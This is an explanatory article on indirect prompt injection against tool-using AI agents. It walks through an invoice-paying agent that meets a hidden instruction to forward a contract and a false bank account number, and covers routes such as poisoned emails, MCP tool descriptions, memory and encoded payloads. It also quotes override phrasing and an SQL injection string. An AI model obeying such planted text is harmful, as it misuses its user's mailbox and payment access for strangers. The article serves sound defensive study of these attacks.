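# Why AI agents should not trust tool outputs, and what that means for their permissions

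## How a tool output enters the context window

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop and can call tools, which are programs that search the web, open files, query a database, send email or move money. A chatbot without tools relies only on its training and its user's messages, but an agent also acts on what its tools return, and much of that text comes from people unknown to its user and developer. Anyone who can put text where a tool will find it can get that text to the model. Attackers exploit this in what security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The permissions an agent should have therefore depend on how far it should trust its tools' outputs.

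The model produces only text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls and feeds the results back to the model. A tool output is whatever a call returns, such as a page, a file, an email, or a database row. At each step, the model can work only with what is in its context window, the sequence of tokens it reads before it produces the next step. A token is a small unit of input, such as a word or part of a word. An agent's principals are the parties whose instructions it should follow, normally the user and the developer who built the application.

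### One turn of the loop

Hugging Face's *Tool use*, a guide to the company's open-source library for running language models, shows a single turn in which a user asks for the temperature in Paris.

1. The harness gives the model a list of messages, together with a description of each tool: its name, its arguments and its purpose.
2. The model writes a structured request. Here it names the temperature function and supplies two arguments, "Paris, France" and "celsius".
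3. The harness reads the request and runs the function.
4. The harness adds the request to the list under the role "assistant", and then adds the result, the string "22", under the role "tool".
5. The harness turns the whole list, old messages and new, into tokens and runs the model again. The model either answers the user or asks for another call, in which case the cycle repeats.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." It receives a tool's description and result, but not the code behind it. In Hugging Face's example, the function is a stub that returns 22 for every city, with a comment that a real one should probably look up the temperature. The model receives only "22" under a tool label and reports that it is 22°C in Paris right now.

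Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, a paper on a security layer for agents, write the same step as a formula. The history H at step t is a list of messages, H(t) = (m₁, …, mₖ). Each message is a pair (r, c). The role r is system, user, assistant or tool, and the content c can be any finite string. If the model calls a tool T with the argument q, the tool returns a string o = T(q), and

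H(t+1) = H(t) · (tool, o)

where the dot means that the new pair goes on the end of the list. (The formula leaves out the message that holds the call itself, which real harnesses append as well.)

The right-hand side does not depend on who wrote o. Suppose an attacker has added a string δ to the page or email that the tool fetched. The update becomes H(t+1) = H(t) · (tool, o ⊕ δ), where ⊕ means mixing the two texts, and the harness performs it in the same way. The history also keeps growing, and a sentence from the first email is still in it when the model chooses its tenth action, unless the conversation has become so long that the software trims it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes this trimming for ChatGPT.

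A developer whose own code runs the tools can inspect o before appending it. But Anthropic runs web search and web fetching on its own servers, so the output normally reaches the model before the developer's application receives it, and any screening of those pages has to happen on Anthropic's side. One request can set off several searches in a row, with the model reading each batch of results and deciding whether to search again.

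### Role labels are tokens too

For convenience, programmers represent a conversation as a list of messages, but a language model takes one sequence of tokens and continues it. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* puts it, a conversation "is still just a sequence of tokens". A small program called a chat template converts the list into that sequence, adding markers around each message and a label for its role. The model learns what the markers mean during fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers train it on text formatted as conversations.

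The conventions for marking messages are arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral-7B-Instruct marks a user's message with `[INST]` and Zephyr-7B uses `<|user|>`. Hugging Face warns that chat models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers, as one would expect if they learned the markers in training.

OpenAI's guide to harmony, the message format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, shows the token numbers in the flattened sequence. Token 200006 opens a message, token 200008 separates the header from the content, and token 200007 closes the message. The role follows the opening token as a word, such as "assistant", which is token 173781 in OpenAI's sample sequence. A tool output has the same format, with the tool's name in place of the role. After the harness adds the output, the model processes the whole sequence again, from the first system message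 to the newest tool result.

Only a few tokens, whose meaning the model learned in training, separate a user's request from a stranger's web page. The model uses these tokens as input to its predictions, just as it uses the text they label.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how strongly role labels, such as "user" and "tool", affect a model's internal representation of who is speaking. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify each token's role from the model's internal activations. They used the same passages under different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the labels' effect on the activations. When the researchers then put text written in the style of a user under a tool label, the classifiers mostly identified it as user text. In the models they studied, a passage's style affected its perceived role more than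 its label did.

Even a model that read every label correctly would learn only the channel through which a text arrived, not who wrote it. Claude's programming interface has no separate tool role. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that results come back inside a message with the role "user", in a block whose type identifies it as a tool result. In OpenAI's Model Spec, the user role covers what people type and is also "a catch-all" for other material that the model is supposed to receive. With the gpt-oss models, the harness returns the model's earlier reasoning to it between tool calls under the assistant label, so a sentence that the model has copied from an email into its reasoning comes back as the model's own words. Developers assign authority based on these labels (the Model Spec gives tool messages none). Authority here means a text's standing to direct the agent, whether or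 not the text is accurate.

### How unchecked text gets in

Untrusted input is text that no principal wrote or checked. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described most of the ways it reaches a model, when tool-using products were only a few months old.

Web pages are the obvious route. An attacker can plant text on a site or in a social media post and use search-engine optimisation to push it up the results. Greshake and colleagues found that text hidden from the human reader could still steer Bing Chat when it read the user's open page through a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. Email is more convenient for an attacker, who can send the text directly to someone whose assistant reads their mailbox instead of waiting for a search to turn up the right page. Attackers can also plant text in files, such as a comment in code that a coding assistant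 imports from a repository, or a document that an assistant uses to answer questions from a company's files. Greshake and colleagues also built an example with the prompt hidden in an image.

Users sometimes paste an attacker's text into the context window themselves. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website altered the text a visitor copied from it, so that the visitor pasted the attacker's words into ChatGPT along with a question. The words arrive in the user's own message, without any tool being involved.

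Tool descriptions enter the context window before the agent calls any tool. Third parties often write them, especially under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover tools on outside servers that supply their own descriptions. Zhao and colleagues point out that a malicious provider can put instructions in these descriptions to influence which tools the agent chooses. OpenAI's harmony format places descriptions of function tools in the developer message, so a third party's text there is labeled with much higher authority than a tool output. Skill files, which users download to teach an agent a new job, also bring outside text into the context. They consist of instructions by design, and Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can identify the hostile ones without considering what the user wanted done.

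Tool outputs can also re-enter the context window through memory. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. If an injection gets the model to copy it into those notes, the model will read it again in a later session, when nobody is looking at the page it came from. Greshake and colleagues also raised the possibility that several applications could share a memory, so that one application's model writes the injected text and another's reads it.

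In larger systems, text can also enter the context window from other agents, because one agent's answer becomes the next agent's tool output. If an assistant hands its web research to a second agent, a planted instruction that the second agent reads may survive into the summary it returns. That summary is labeled as coming from the second agent, not from the web page that contained the instruction. Greshake and colleagues described an extreme form, a worm in which each email assistant that reads the poisoned message sends it on to others.

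Attackers can chain these routes. The first text may contain only a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, or the payload may arrive encoded and become readable only when the model runs a program to decode it. A filter that inspects the first page will find little. The user has even less chance of noticing the attack. According to OpenAI's Model Spec, users typically see their own messages and the assistant's replies, but only sometimes see the messages to and from tools.

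### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and is modeled on SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In the first cases, the attacker was the user, who overrode the developer's instructions to the model by typing something such as a request to disregard all previous directions.

Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the adversary is. In direct prompt injection, the application's user is the adversary and crafts an input to get past the developer's guardrails. In indirect prompt injection, the user is trustworthy and the hostile text is in the content that the model processes for that user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party, neither the user nor the AI, and classes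 them as social engineering, like phishing emails and web scams.

The distinction between direct and indirect attackers matters for permissions because a direct attacker works from his own account, while an indirect attacker uses the mailbox, files and payment rights that someone else has given the agent.

Greshake and colleagues named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. They classified attacks by what the attacker gains, such as stolen data, fraud, manipulated summaries or denial of service, rather than by technique, because techniques would change. They attacked test applications of their own and real products, namely Bing Chat running on GPT-4 and code-completion engines. They observed that an attacker may not need to script the attack, since a model given only a goal can work out some of the steps, and this observation has held up. The demonstrations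 show that such attacks could work against those systems, but they are qualitative and don't measure how often an attack would succeed. In *Compromising LLMs*, a short note from August 2023, Simon Willison, the developer who had popularised the term "prompt injection" the year before, called the paper the most thorough review of the subject he had seen.

An attacker can plant text in a tool output that tells the agent to do something (a planted instruction) or that gives it false data without changing its task (a planted fact). An agent that refuses every instruction arriving through a tool could still act on a false number, because it called the tool to get data to use.

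*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives some idea of how readily models adopt wrong data. Its opening example is a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, where the answer is 127. Across more than ten million trials with twelve models, models were more likely to adopt a wrong value when they already leaned towards that same mistake. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to judge it still adopted it in 93 to 100% of cases when it was presented as evidence.

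These were reasoning problems with answers that a model could verify, so the percentages do not transfer to an agent working in a mailbox. The agent may well do worse there, because a model can redo a sum but cannot check a supplier's bank account number from its training.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small firm's bookkeeper asks an agent to read this month's supplier emails and pay the invoices that are due. The agent has four tools, which let it read mail, read files, send mail and send payments. Calls to the last two are consequential actions, meaning tool calls that change something outside the agent or send data out.

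Three emails are waiting. The cleaning company has sent an ordinary invoice. The printing company's email also contains an invoice, followed by a planted instruction in white type on a white background to forward the firm's supply contract to an outside address. The courier's email has the right amount but contains a planted fact, a new account number that belongs to the attacker. The attacker may have forged the senders' addresses or broken into the suppliers' mailboxes, but the agent receives the same text either way.

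After the first tool call the message list looks like this, in simplified form, with the user's words in bold.

| Message | Role | Content | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | developer | Standing instructions and descriptions of the four tools | The developer, and whoever supplied the tools |
| 2 | user | **Read this month's supplier emails and pay the invoices that are due.** | The user |
| 3 | assistant | A call to the mail reader for this month's supplier emails | The model |
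| 4 | tool | Three invoices, a request to forward the supply contract, and a changed account number | The suppliers and the attacker |

The user wrote twelve words of this list. The fourth message, by far the longest, reaches the model as one string under one label. That string contains the genuine invoices, the request about the contract and the false account number. The model now runs again and chooses its next call based on the entire list.

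Discarding the fourth message would be safe, but the agent would then lack the amounts and account numbers it needs, which appear nowhere else in the list. Ye and colleagues describe a tool label as a sign of outside content "which should be incorporated, but never obeyed". To fulfil the bookkeeper's request, the agent has to use the data in the message without following any instructions in it.

The two attacks would look quite different in the agent's later calls. To carry out the planted instruction, the agent has to open a file and send an email, neither of which the bookkeeper asked for. Anthropic describes a similar attack on agents that operate a web browser, in which a supposed vendor inquiry contains white text telling the agent to forward all mail containing the word "confidential" before drafting the replies the user wanted. The planted fact requires no extra step. The agent makes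 a payment the bookkeeper asked for, to the courier and for the correct sum, but one argument of the call is wrong.

The wording of the request somewhat affects the risk. OpenAI advises users against instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they leave more room for hidden text to mislead the model. The bookkeeper has been more specific, naming the task and the kind of email, but she has left the agent to find out from the emails themselves which invoices are due and where the money should go.

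## The rule that tool outputs carry no authority

When the bookkeeper asks her agent to pay this month's invoices, she gives it access to her mailbox, the firm's files and its bank account for that job only. Whoever hid the line about the supply contract in the printing company's email has no authority over how the agent uses that access, because the bookkeeper did not agree to let everyone who writes to her direct the agent. The agent can treat the line as evidence that somebody wants the contract, and perhaps that the email is hostile, but not as a reason to send the contract.

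Office workers already treat letters this way. A secretary who opens a letter reading "give the bearer the keys to the safe" shows it to the boss instead of handing over the keys.

Responsibility is another reason to give tool outputs no authority. Companies that build products on Anthropic's model Claude must accept Anthropic's usage policies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's published account of how Claude should think and behave, explains that accepting these policies makes the companies responsible for appropriate use on their platforms. Whoever wrote a web page has accepted no such responsibility, and often could not be found if something went wrong.

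Ranking tool outputs below everything the developer and the user have written is not enough, because a ranking only settles conflicts, and attackers can nearly always find something that the developer and the user forgot to forbid. Neither the bookkeeper nor the developer told the agent not to forward the supply contract, so the email's request to forward it conflicts with nothing they wrote. An agent that gave the email even the lowest rank would have an instruction to forward the contract and no reason to refuse.

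OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, included tools in its ranking of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that edition, gives the order as platform, developer, user, tool, although OpenAI was already telling its models to treat instructions in tool outputs as information. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 edition no longer ranked tools and told models to ignore untrusted data by default.

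### How OpenAI and Anthropic word the rule

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI sorts all text into six levels.

| Level | What belongs to it | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec's fixed rules | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or group of users | Root rules |
| Developer | Developers' messages and some defaults | Root and system rules |
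| User | Users' messages and some defaults | Any level above |
| Guideline | Defaults on matters such as style | Any level above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool outputs, the model's own messages, and quoted text, images and attachments in any message | Nothing to override |

The model should first collect every instruction that might apply, but only from the Model Spec and the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It should then drop any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake. The model therefore excludes the line in white type before it compares any instructions.

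OpenAI gives the model's own earlier messages no authority either. In principle, a planted instruction therefore still has no authority after the model copies it into its notes or reasoning. Text at a lower level also should not change how the model interprets a rule at a higher one, whether that text is a direct command to ignore previous instructions, a warning that thousands will die, or a clever reading of the Model Spec.

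One of OpenAI's examples is a spam filter for blog comments. A comment promotes a cryptocurrency and includes a note to language models that it is definitely not spam. The filter should still mark the comment as spam, and the note is, if anything, further evidence that it is.

Pasted text is harder to handle because it arrives in the user's own message. In another example, a user pastes an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to work out where the pasted text begins and ends, treat it as if it were in quotation marks, write the summary, and ask whether the user meant the last part. OpenAI strongly advises developers to put outside text in a specially marked block, so that the model doesn't have to guess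 where it begins and ends.

Anthropic gives Claude three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on its models, and users. Askell and colleagues class everyone and everything else in a conversation as non-principals. These include other people, other AI agents, and "conversational inputs" such as tool results, documents and search results, whether a user supplied them or Claude fetched them. Claude should treat instructions in these inputs as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not simply carry them out, but it should take their presence into account when deciding how to do what its principals want.

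The constitution applies the same roles to teams of agents. When one instance of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator or user, but the results they send back are conversational inputs and have no authority over it. An instruction planted on a web page therefore doesn't gain authority when a subagent includes it in a report.

OpenAI puts this more firmly, as a rule with "MUST" in capitals. Askell and colleagues include it in a paragraph on good judgment, in keeping with their general preference for judgment over strict rules. But they accept that firm rules are better where not having them would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Prompt injection looks like such a case, so OpenAI's wording seems to suit it better.

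Both companies revised these documents in 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* describes Anthropic's earlier constitution as basically a list of individual principles. The January 2026 edition gives reasons and sets out the different principals. *Claude's Constitution*, the copy on Anthropic's website, opens with an almost identical preface.

OpenAI published new editions of its Model Spec in August and October. The August edition added clarifications about teenagers and a section on what the model can and cannot do, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The October revision was larger, and OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganised the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent.

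The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Two of the changes he lists bear on tool outputs. OpenAI now names manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, whereas the October 2025 edition mentioned hostile websites only as one way a model might end up with the wrong goal. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user, even one in a hurry, can now explicitly override it. A web page still cannot, as long as it has no authority. thezvi regrets the change, though he reports that when he consulted Claude Opus, its answer was that the move made no practical difference.

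### Delegation

Sometimes a user wants the agent to follow the instructions in a text. OpenAI therefore lets principals delegate authority to it, either explicitly or by implication.

In OpenAI's example of explicit delegation, the developer of a shop's customer-service agent passes on a customer's written preferences and tells the agent to use them for style only. The preferences ask the agent to end each reply with "Thank you for shopping at Acme!" and to grant any shipping discount the customer wants. The agent should include the thank-you but refuse free shipping, because the developer delegated authority only over style. OpenAI marks an agent as wrong if it grants free shipping, and also if it refuses but leaves out the thank-you.

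Implicit delegation is more common in practice and much less clear-cut. Programmers keep a README file in a project to explain how it works, and many now add a file called AGENTS.md with directions for coding agents. A user who asks an agent to build a feature expects it to follow these files, though the user may never have read them. The same folders can also contain text by strangers, such as comments in borrowed code. OpenAI gives the model four possible responses to an instruction it finds in these folders. The invented examples in the last column assume the user has asked for a search box on a shop's website.

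| Response | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the instruction | It clearly has nothing to do with the task | A code comment tells AI agents to praise the comment's author in every reply |
| Follow it | The user clearly intends it and the risk is low | AGENTS.md asks for a test with each new function |
| Ask the user | The user may intend it, but it could have serious side effects | The README says to rebuild the customer database before testing |
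| Proceed on a best guess and say so prominently | All other cases | An old note asks for new pages to go in a folder that nothing else uses |

To choose among these, the model should consider which tool call produced the text, how far the user's instructions allow following it, and how much the user probably knows about and controls the text. OpenAI wants the model to trust an AGENTS.md file in the current project more than a file called stuff.txt in a downloads folder, and not to trust a random web page at all. The model should also consider its scope of autonomy, the limits it and the user have agreed on for the job.

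These instructions are sensible for a careful reader, but an attacker can read them too. A planted instruction to run a setup script before the tests looks like something the user intends, and most such scripts are harmless, so the model will tend to place it in the second row of the table. A file's location is also weak evidence of who controls it. If the user just downloaded the whole project from the internet, a stranger wrote its AGENTS.md. The model would have to discover or guess this before it could apply OpenAI's advice about what the user controls.

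OpenAI gives a hard case involving an internal wiki. A user tells the agent that the IT department has updated its procedures and asks it to follow the instructions on a certain wiki page for the team's accounts. The user has explicitly delegated to a source that an employee would normally trust. But an attacker has broken into the wiki and added directions among the ordinary policy updates to switch off two-factor authentication (a second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone) and give outside accounts administrative access. The agent should report what it found, explain why it is suspicious, and ask the user to confirm before it changes anything.

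The user in this example delegated authority to an address, so anyone who can edit the page there has that authority, including someone who broke in after the user last looked. OpenAI lists this as one of the situations where the origin of an instruction is unclear and the model should ask before doing anything with serious consequences.

The agent catches the attack only because the directions are so odd, since no competent IT department would want two-factor authentication switched off. If the attacker had only changed the address of the team's backup server, the page would have looked normal. thezvi complains that many of the examples in the October 2026 edition have "overdetermined answers" and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases, and *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* made much the same criticism of the February 2025 edition. The criticism applies to the wiki example too.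 A model could learn from it to stop at alarming instructions and still follow every planted instruction that looks routine.

### Authority and reliability

An agent has to judge separately whether a text has the authority to direct it and whether the text is likely to be true. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of content from poor websites. Neither source has the authority to give Claude orders. A user does have authority, but may still be wrong about a fact, such as the size of a bill.

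The grammar of a tool output is a poor guide to whether the agent should act on it. Suppose the cleaning company's email says "Please pay £180 by the 30th." This is phrased as an instruction, but the agent should pay because the bookkeeper asked it to pay what is due, and the email is evidence that £180 is due on the 30th. If she had asked only for a list of outstanding invoices, the agent should add this one to the list without paying it.

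The agent can apply this test to each email by treating the text only as evidence and asking whether the action still follows from the user's request. Forwarding the supply contract does not, but paying the courier does, even with the attacker's account number, so the rule about authority doesn't prevent that payment. The agent also needs to question whether an email is good enough evidence for a change of bank account. It could compare the account number with the one used for last month's payment, or ask the bookkeeper to ring the courier on a phone number she already has.

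OpenAI seems to have had this kind of fraud in mind. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French report on the October 2026 edition, describes an agent allowed to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. The supplier's bank details can still give it reason to stop. The October 2025 edition already told models to consider, before any tool call, how trustworthy the tool and the party at the other end are.

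Another example in the new edition, which thezvi quotes, concerns a fact that is probably true. A user asks for chicken pad thai from anywhere nearby, and the agent has access to an old order confirmation in which the user told a restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the agent to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note to the order. It rejects both placing the order without mentioning the allergy and adding the note without asking. It objects to the unasked note on privacy grounds, since the user had told a restaurant and not the agent. But the same procedure, telling the user about relevant information in a tool output and asking before acting on it, would work equally well for the courier's new account number.

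An obvious objection to this rule is that an agent that follows nothing it reads is useless. To install a program, it has to follow the installation guide. To fix an error, it often has to run the command given in the error message. A travel agent that will not follow the instructions on an airline's booking form cannot book a flight. Anthropic takes this problem seriously, and Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'" from the company's point of view.

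Neither company is asking for such an agent, though. An installation guide is information about how to install a program, and an agent can follow every step because the user wants the program installed, not because the guide has any authority.

This answer has a weakness: if an agent may do whatever a text suggests so long as it helps with the task, an attacker can give advice instead of orders. In another OpenAI example, a user gives an income and a social security number and asks about qualifying for a tax credit. The agent finds a page that offers instant verification to visitors who insert both numbers into a web address and open it. Doing so would send the numbers to the site's owner, even though the suggestion is on topic and visiting a web page is normally harmless. OpenAI wants the agent to keep searching and answer from official sources.

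So the objection works against an absolute ban on following what one reads, but not against the rule that OpenAI and Anthropic actually wrote. It does show how much that rule relies on the model's judgment. Even when a web page is labeled as having no authority, the model still has to judge whether a step suggested on the page serves the user or the page's author, often with little to go on except the text that the author wrote.

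### How well models keep to the rule

Both companies present these documents as aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a target, usually set somewhere between the present and three months ahead. OpenAI says its models fall short partly because training can lag behind a new edition or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and cannot cover every situation that arises in use. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI repeated in October 2026 that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document. Anthropic uses its constitution at various stages of training, according to its *Claude’s new constitution*, and also warns that Claude may not always live up to it.

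OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured the gap. It divided the Model Spec into 225 specific clauses and used 596 short conversations to test whether models comply with them. Language models helped write the conversations, and at least one researcher reviewed each. Every conversation came with a note on what would count as compliance. A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the tested model's response alongside the Model Spec and the note, and scored it from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe took the median of five scores and counted 6 or 7 as compliant.

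| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement after GPT-4o is probably real, but the comparison somewhat favors the newer models because OpenAI trained the older ones before it wrote some of the rules. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, including its own, and scored highest, though Guo and Wolfe checked the scoring notes against human judgments of sample responses. They advise against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, since a lapse in style counts as much as a dangerous one.

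The figures are of little help in judging how models treat tool outputs. Guo and Wolfe left out agentic settings, which OpenAI measures internally with other tests, and they used simple everyday requests instead of adversarial ones. They compare models by the Model Spec's main sections, where the rule on untrusted data is one small part of the chain of command. Even a separate score for that rule would be very rough, because they used only two or three conversations per clause. GPT-5.4 Thinking's 87% is therefore no basis for estimating how often it would forward the supply contract.

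## Why a model cannot guarantee the rule: arguments from security theory

Web developers can now prevent SQL injection, the attack prompt injection is named after, almost completely by separating data from the database's instructions. If developers could do the same inside a language model, they could guarantee that a tool output never acts as an instruction. So far they cannot, for reasons that resemble problems security engineers studied long before language models existed.

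### What a database enforces

SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose the bookkeeper's accounting program looks up a supplier's bank account by name. A careless programmer has it paste whatever she types between two quotation marks:

```
SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'City Couriers'
```

If someone types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database takes the rest as part of the query. It now looks for suppliers whose name is x or for whom a equals a, and returns every account in the table. The cure is a parameterised query:

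```
SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?
```

The program sends the typed text separately from the query. The database parses the query first, which fixes its structure as a comparison of one column with one value, and the text can only fill the question mark. The database then searches for a supplier literally called `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds none. No other wording will help the attacker, because the database never parses the text as SQL.

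A developer can also write a prompt with a gap in it, such as "Summarise this email: ?". But the harness fills the gap before the model runs, and the model has no separate parser to process the request before the email is added. It interprets both together, using the same learned computation.

In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned security professionals against treating the two problems alike. Inside a model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and advises readers to beware of products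 that claim to stop it.

His point about next-token prediction explains why nothing forces a model to keep instructions and data apart. It does not show how often a model will fail to do so, since a system that only predicts tokens can still get most sums right.

Parameterised queries also do not protect against planted facts. If an attacker had changed the courier's account number in the table, the query would return the wrong number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents would be open to the same kind of error even if instructions were separated from data.

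### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. The phrase adapts a term from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and kept them in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging output. He didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

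Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse the billing file's name, but then somebody would have to update it for every new sensitive file. It could refuse the whole directory, but some people had a legitimate reason to write there. He thought the compiler failed because it drew authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and could not specify which one it was using. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises a program to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

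The invoice agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The people who write to the bookkeeper have no access to the firm's bank account, but they can get text to the agent, which does. The remedy works less well for the agent. Tymshare's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model has no separate code for obeying the bookkeeper and for reading her mail. If the developer required the model to state whose authority it was using for each payment, the model could get that wrong too.

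Capabilities can still limit what a confused agent is able to do. If the bookkeeper gave the agent a capability to pay only the courier's existing account, it could not pay the attacker's account. But the bookkeeper would have to know the existing account in advance, and she had asked the agent to find out from the emails where to send the money.

### Biba's integrity levels

A confused deputy lets someone with little authority influence an action that requires a lot of it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines what it means for a program to be free of such attacks and relates that definition to the older idea of information-flow integrity.

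Kenneth Biba developed that idea in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force. Every program and every piece of data receives an integrity level. For data, the level depends on how much damage tampering could do. Let i(s) be the level of a program s and i(o) the level of a piece of data o. Biba's strict policy has two main rules:

- s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o)
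- s may change o only if i(o) ≤ i(s)

A program can therefore read only data at its own level or above, and change only data at its own level or below. Information can stay at the same level or fall as it passes between programs, but it can never rise, however many programs handle it. The proof holds whatever the programs do with the information, so it would hold for a language model that nobody fully understands. It also covers planted facts, because the rules treat a sentence that gives an account number the same as one that gives an order.

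The bookkeeper wants an agent that can both read her emails and make payments, which the strict policy forbids. Her emails have low integrity because anyone can send her one, and payments need high integrity.

Biba also described two looser policies. Under the low-water-mark policy a program may read anything, but its level then falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read:

i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

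The agent would start with the right to make payments and lose it on opening the first email. David C recommends nearly the same rule, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it processes. He takes it from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Biba had already warned in MITRE's report that the low-water mark has "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can lock itself out of data it needs by reading the wrong thing, and can recover only by starting again.

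Under Biba's ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its integrity level, but it is responsible for checking what it reads. An agent that has a mailbox and a payment tool in the same loop works this way. The model does the checking, so the arrangement is only as safe as the model's judgment. Some newer systems instead enforce integrity labels in software outside the model.

### Measuring separation inside a model

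Researchers have also tried to find out how well models separate instructions from data on their own. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, treated a model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They then took a task s, some data d, and an unrelated request x, which they called a probe, and defined the model's separation score as

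sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures how much two sets of possible answers differ, and E is the average over many examples. The formula compares the model's behaviour when the probe is in the data with its behaviour when the probe is in the instructions. A model that joined its two inputs would process the same text both times and score zero.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model, so Zverev and colleagues used probes, which are requests whose answers contain a telltale word. In one example, the model must classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the passage ends by asking for the name of a group of crows. The word "murder" is unlikely to appear in the answer unless the model has followed that request. For the probes that produced the telltale word when placed in the instructions, they measured how often the word was absent when the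 same probe was placed in the data. They tested nine models on 9,160 such examples, with the instructions in the system message and the data in the user message. They also tried three ways of improving the result. The table gives averages for the seven open-weight models, and "utility" is the share of probes a model answered when they were in the instructions.

| Method | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
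| Plain system and user messages | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best of several handwritten prompts | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Computer-optimised string of tokens | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly solved the problem by this measure, but the fine-tuned models also ignored many more of the requests they were supposed to follow. GPT-4 did better: a good prompt raised its score from 20.8% to 95.3% and also increased its utility. However, GPT-4 had helped write the test data, and it still followed hundreds of probes despite being told not to. With plain messages, larger models did no better than smaller ones in the same family, and often did worse. Zverev and colleagues suspected that the smaller models struggled to do two things at once.

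These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A user message is also a poor substitute for data, since developers train models to obey users. The definition has limits that newer models will not remove. It covers only a single exchange with harmless probes, and a model could score 100% while accepting every false account number it was given.

One response has been to change the model itself. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Ordinarily, the word "forward" gets the same embedding in the user's request and in a stranger's email. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gave data tokens different embeddings by splitting the list into pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The surrounding software decides which tokens count as data, so an attacker cannot change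 that by typing a marker into an email. The models then underwent ordinary fine-tuning, with no examples of attacks.

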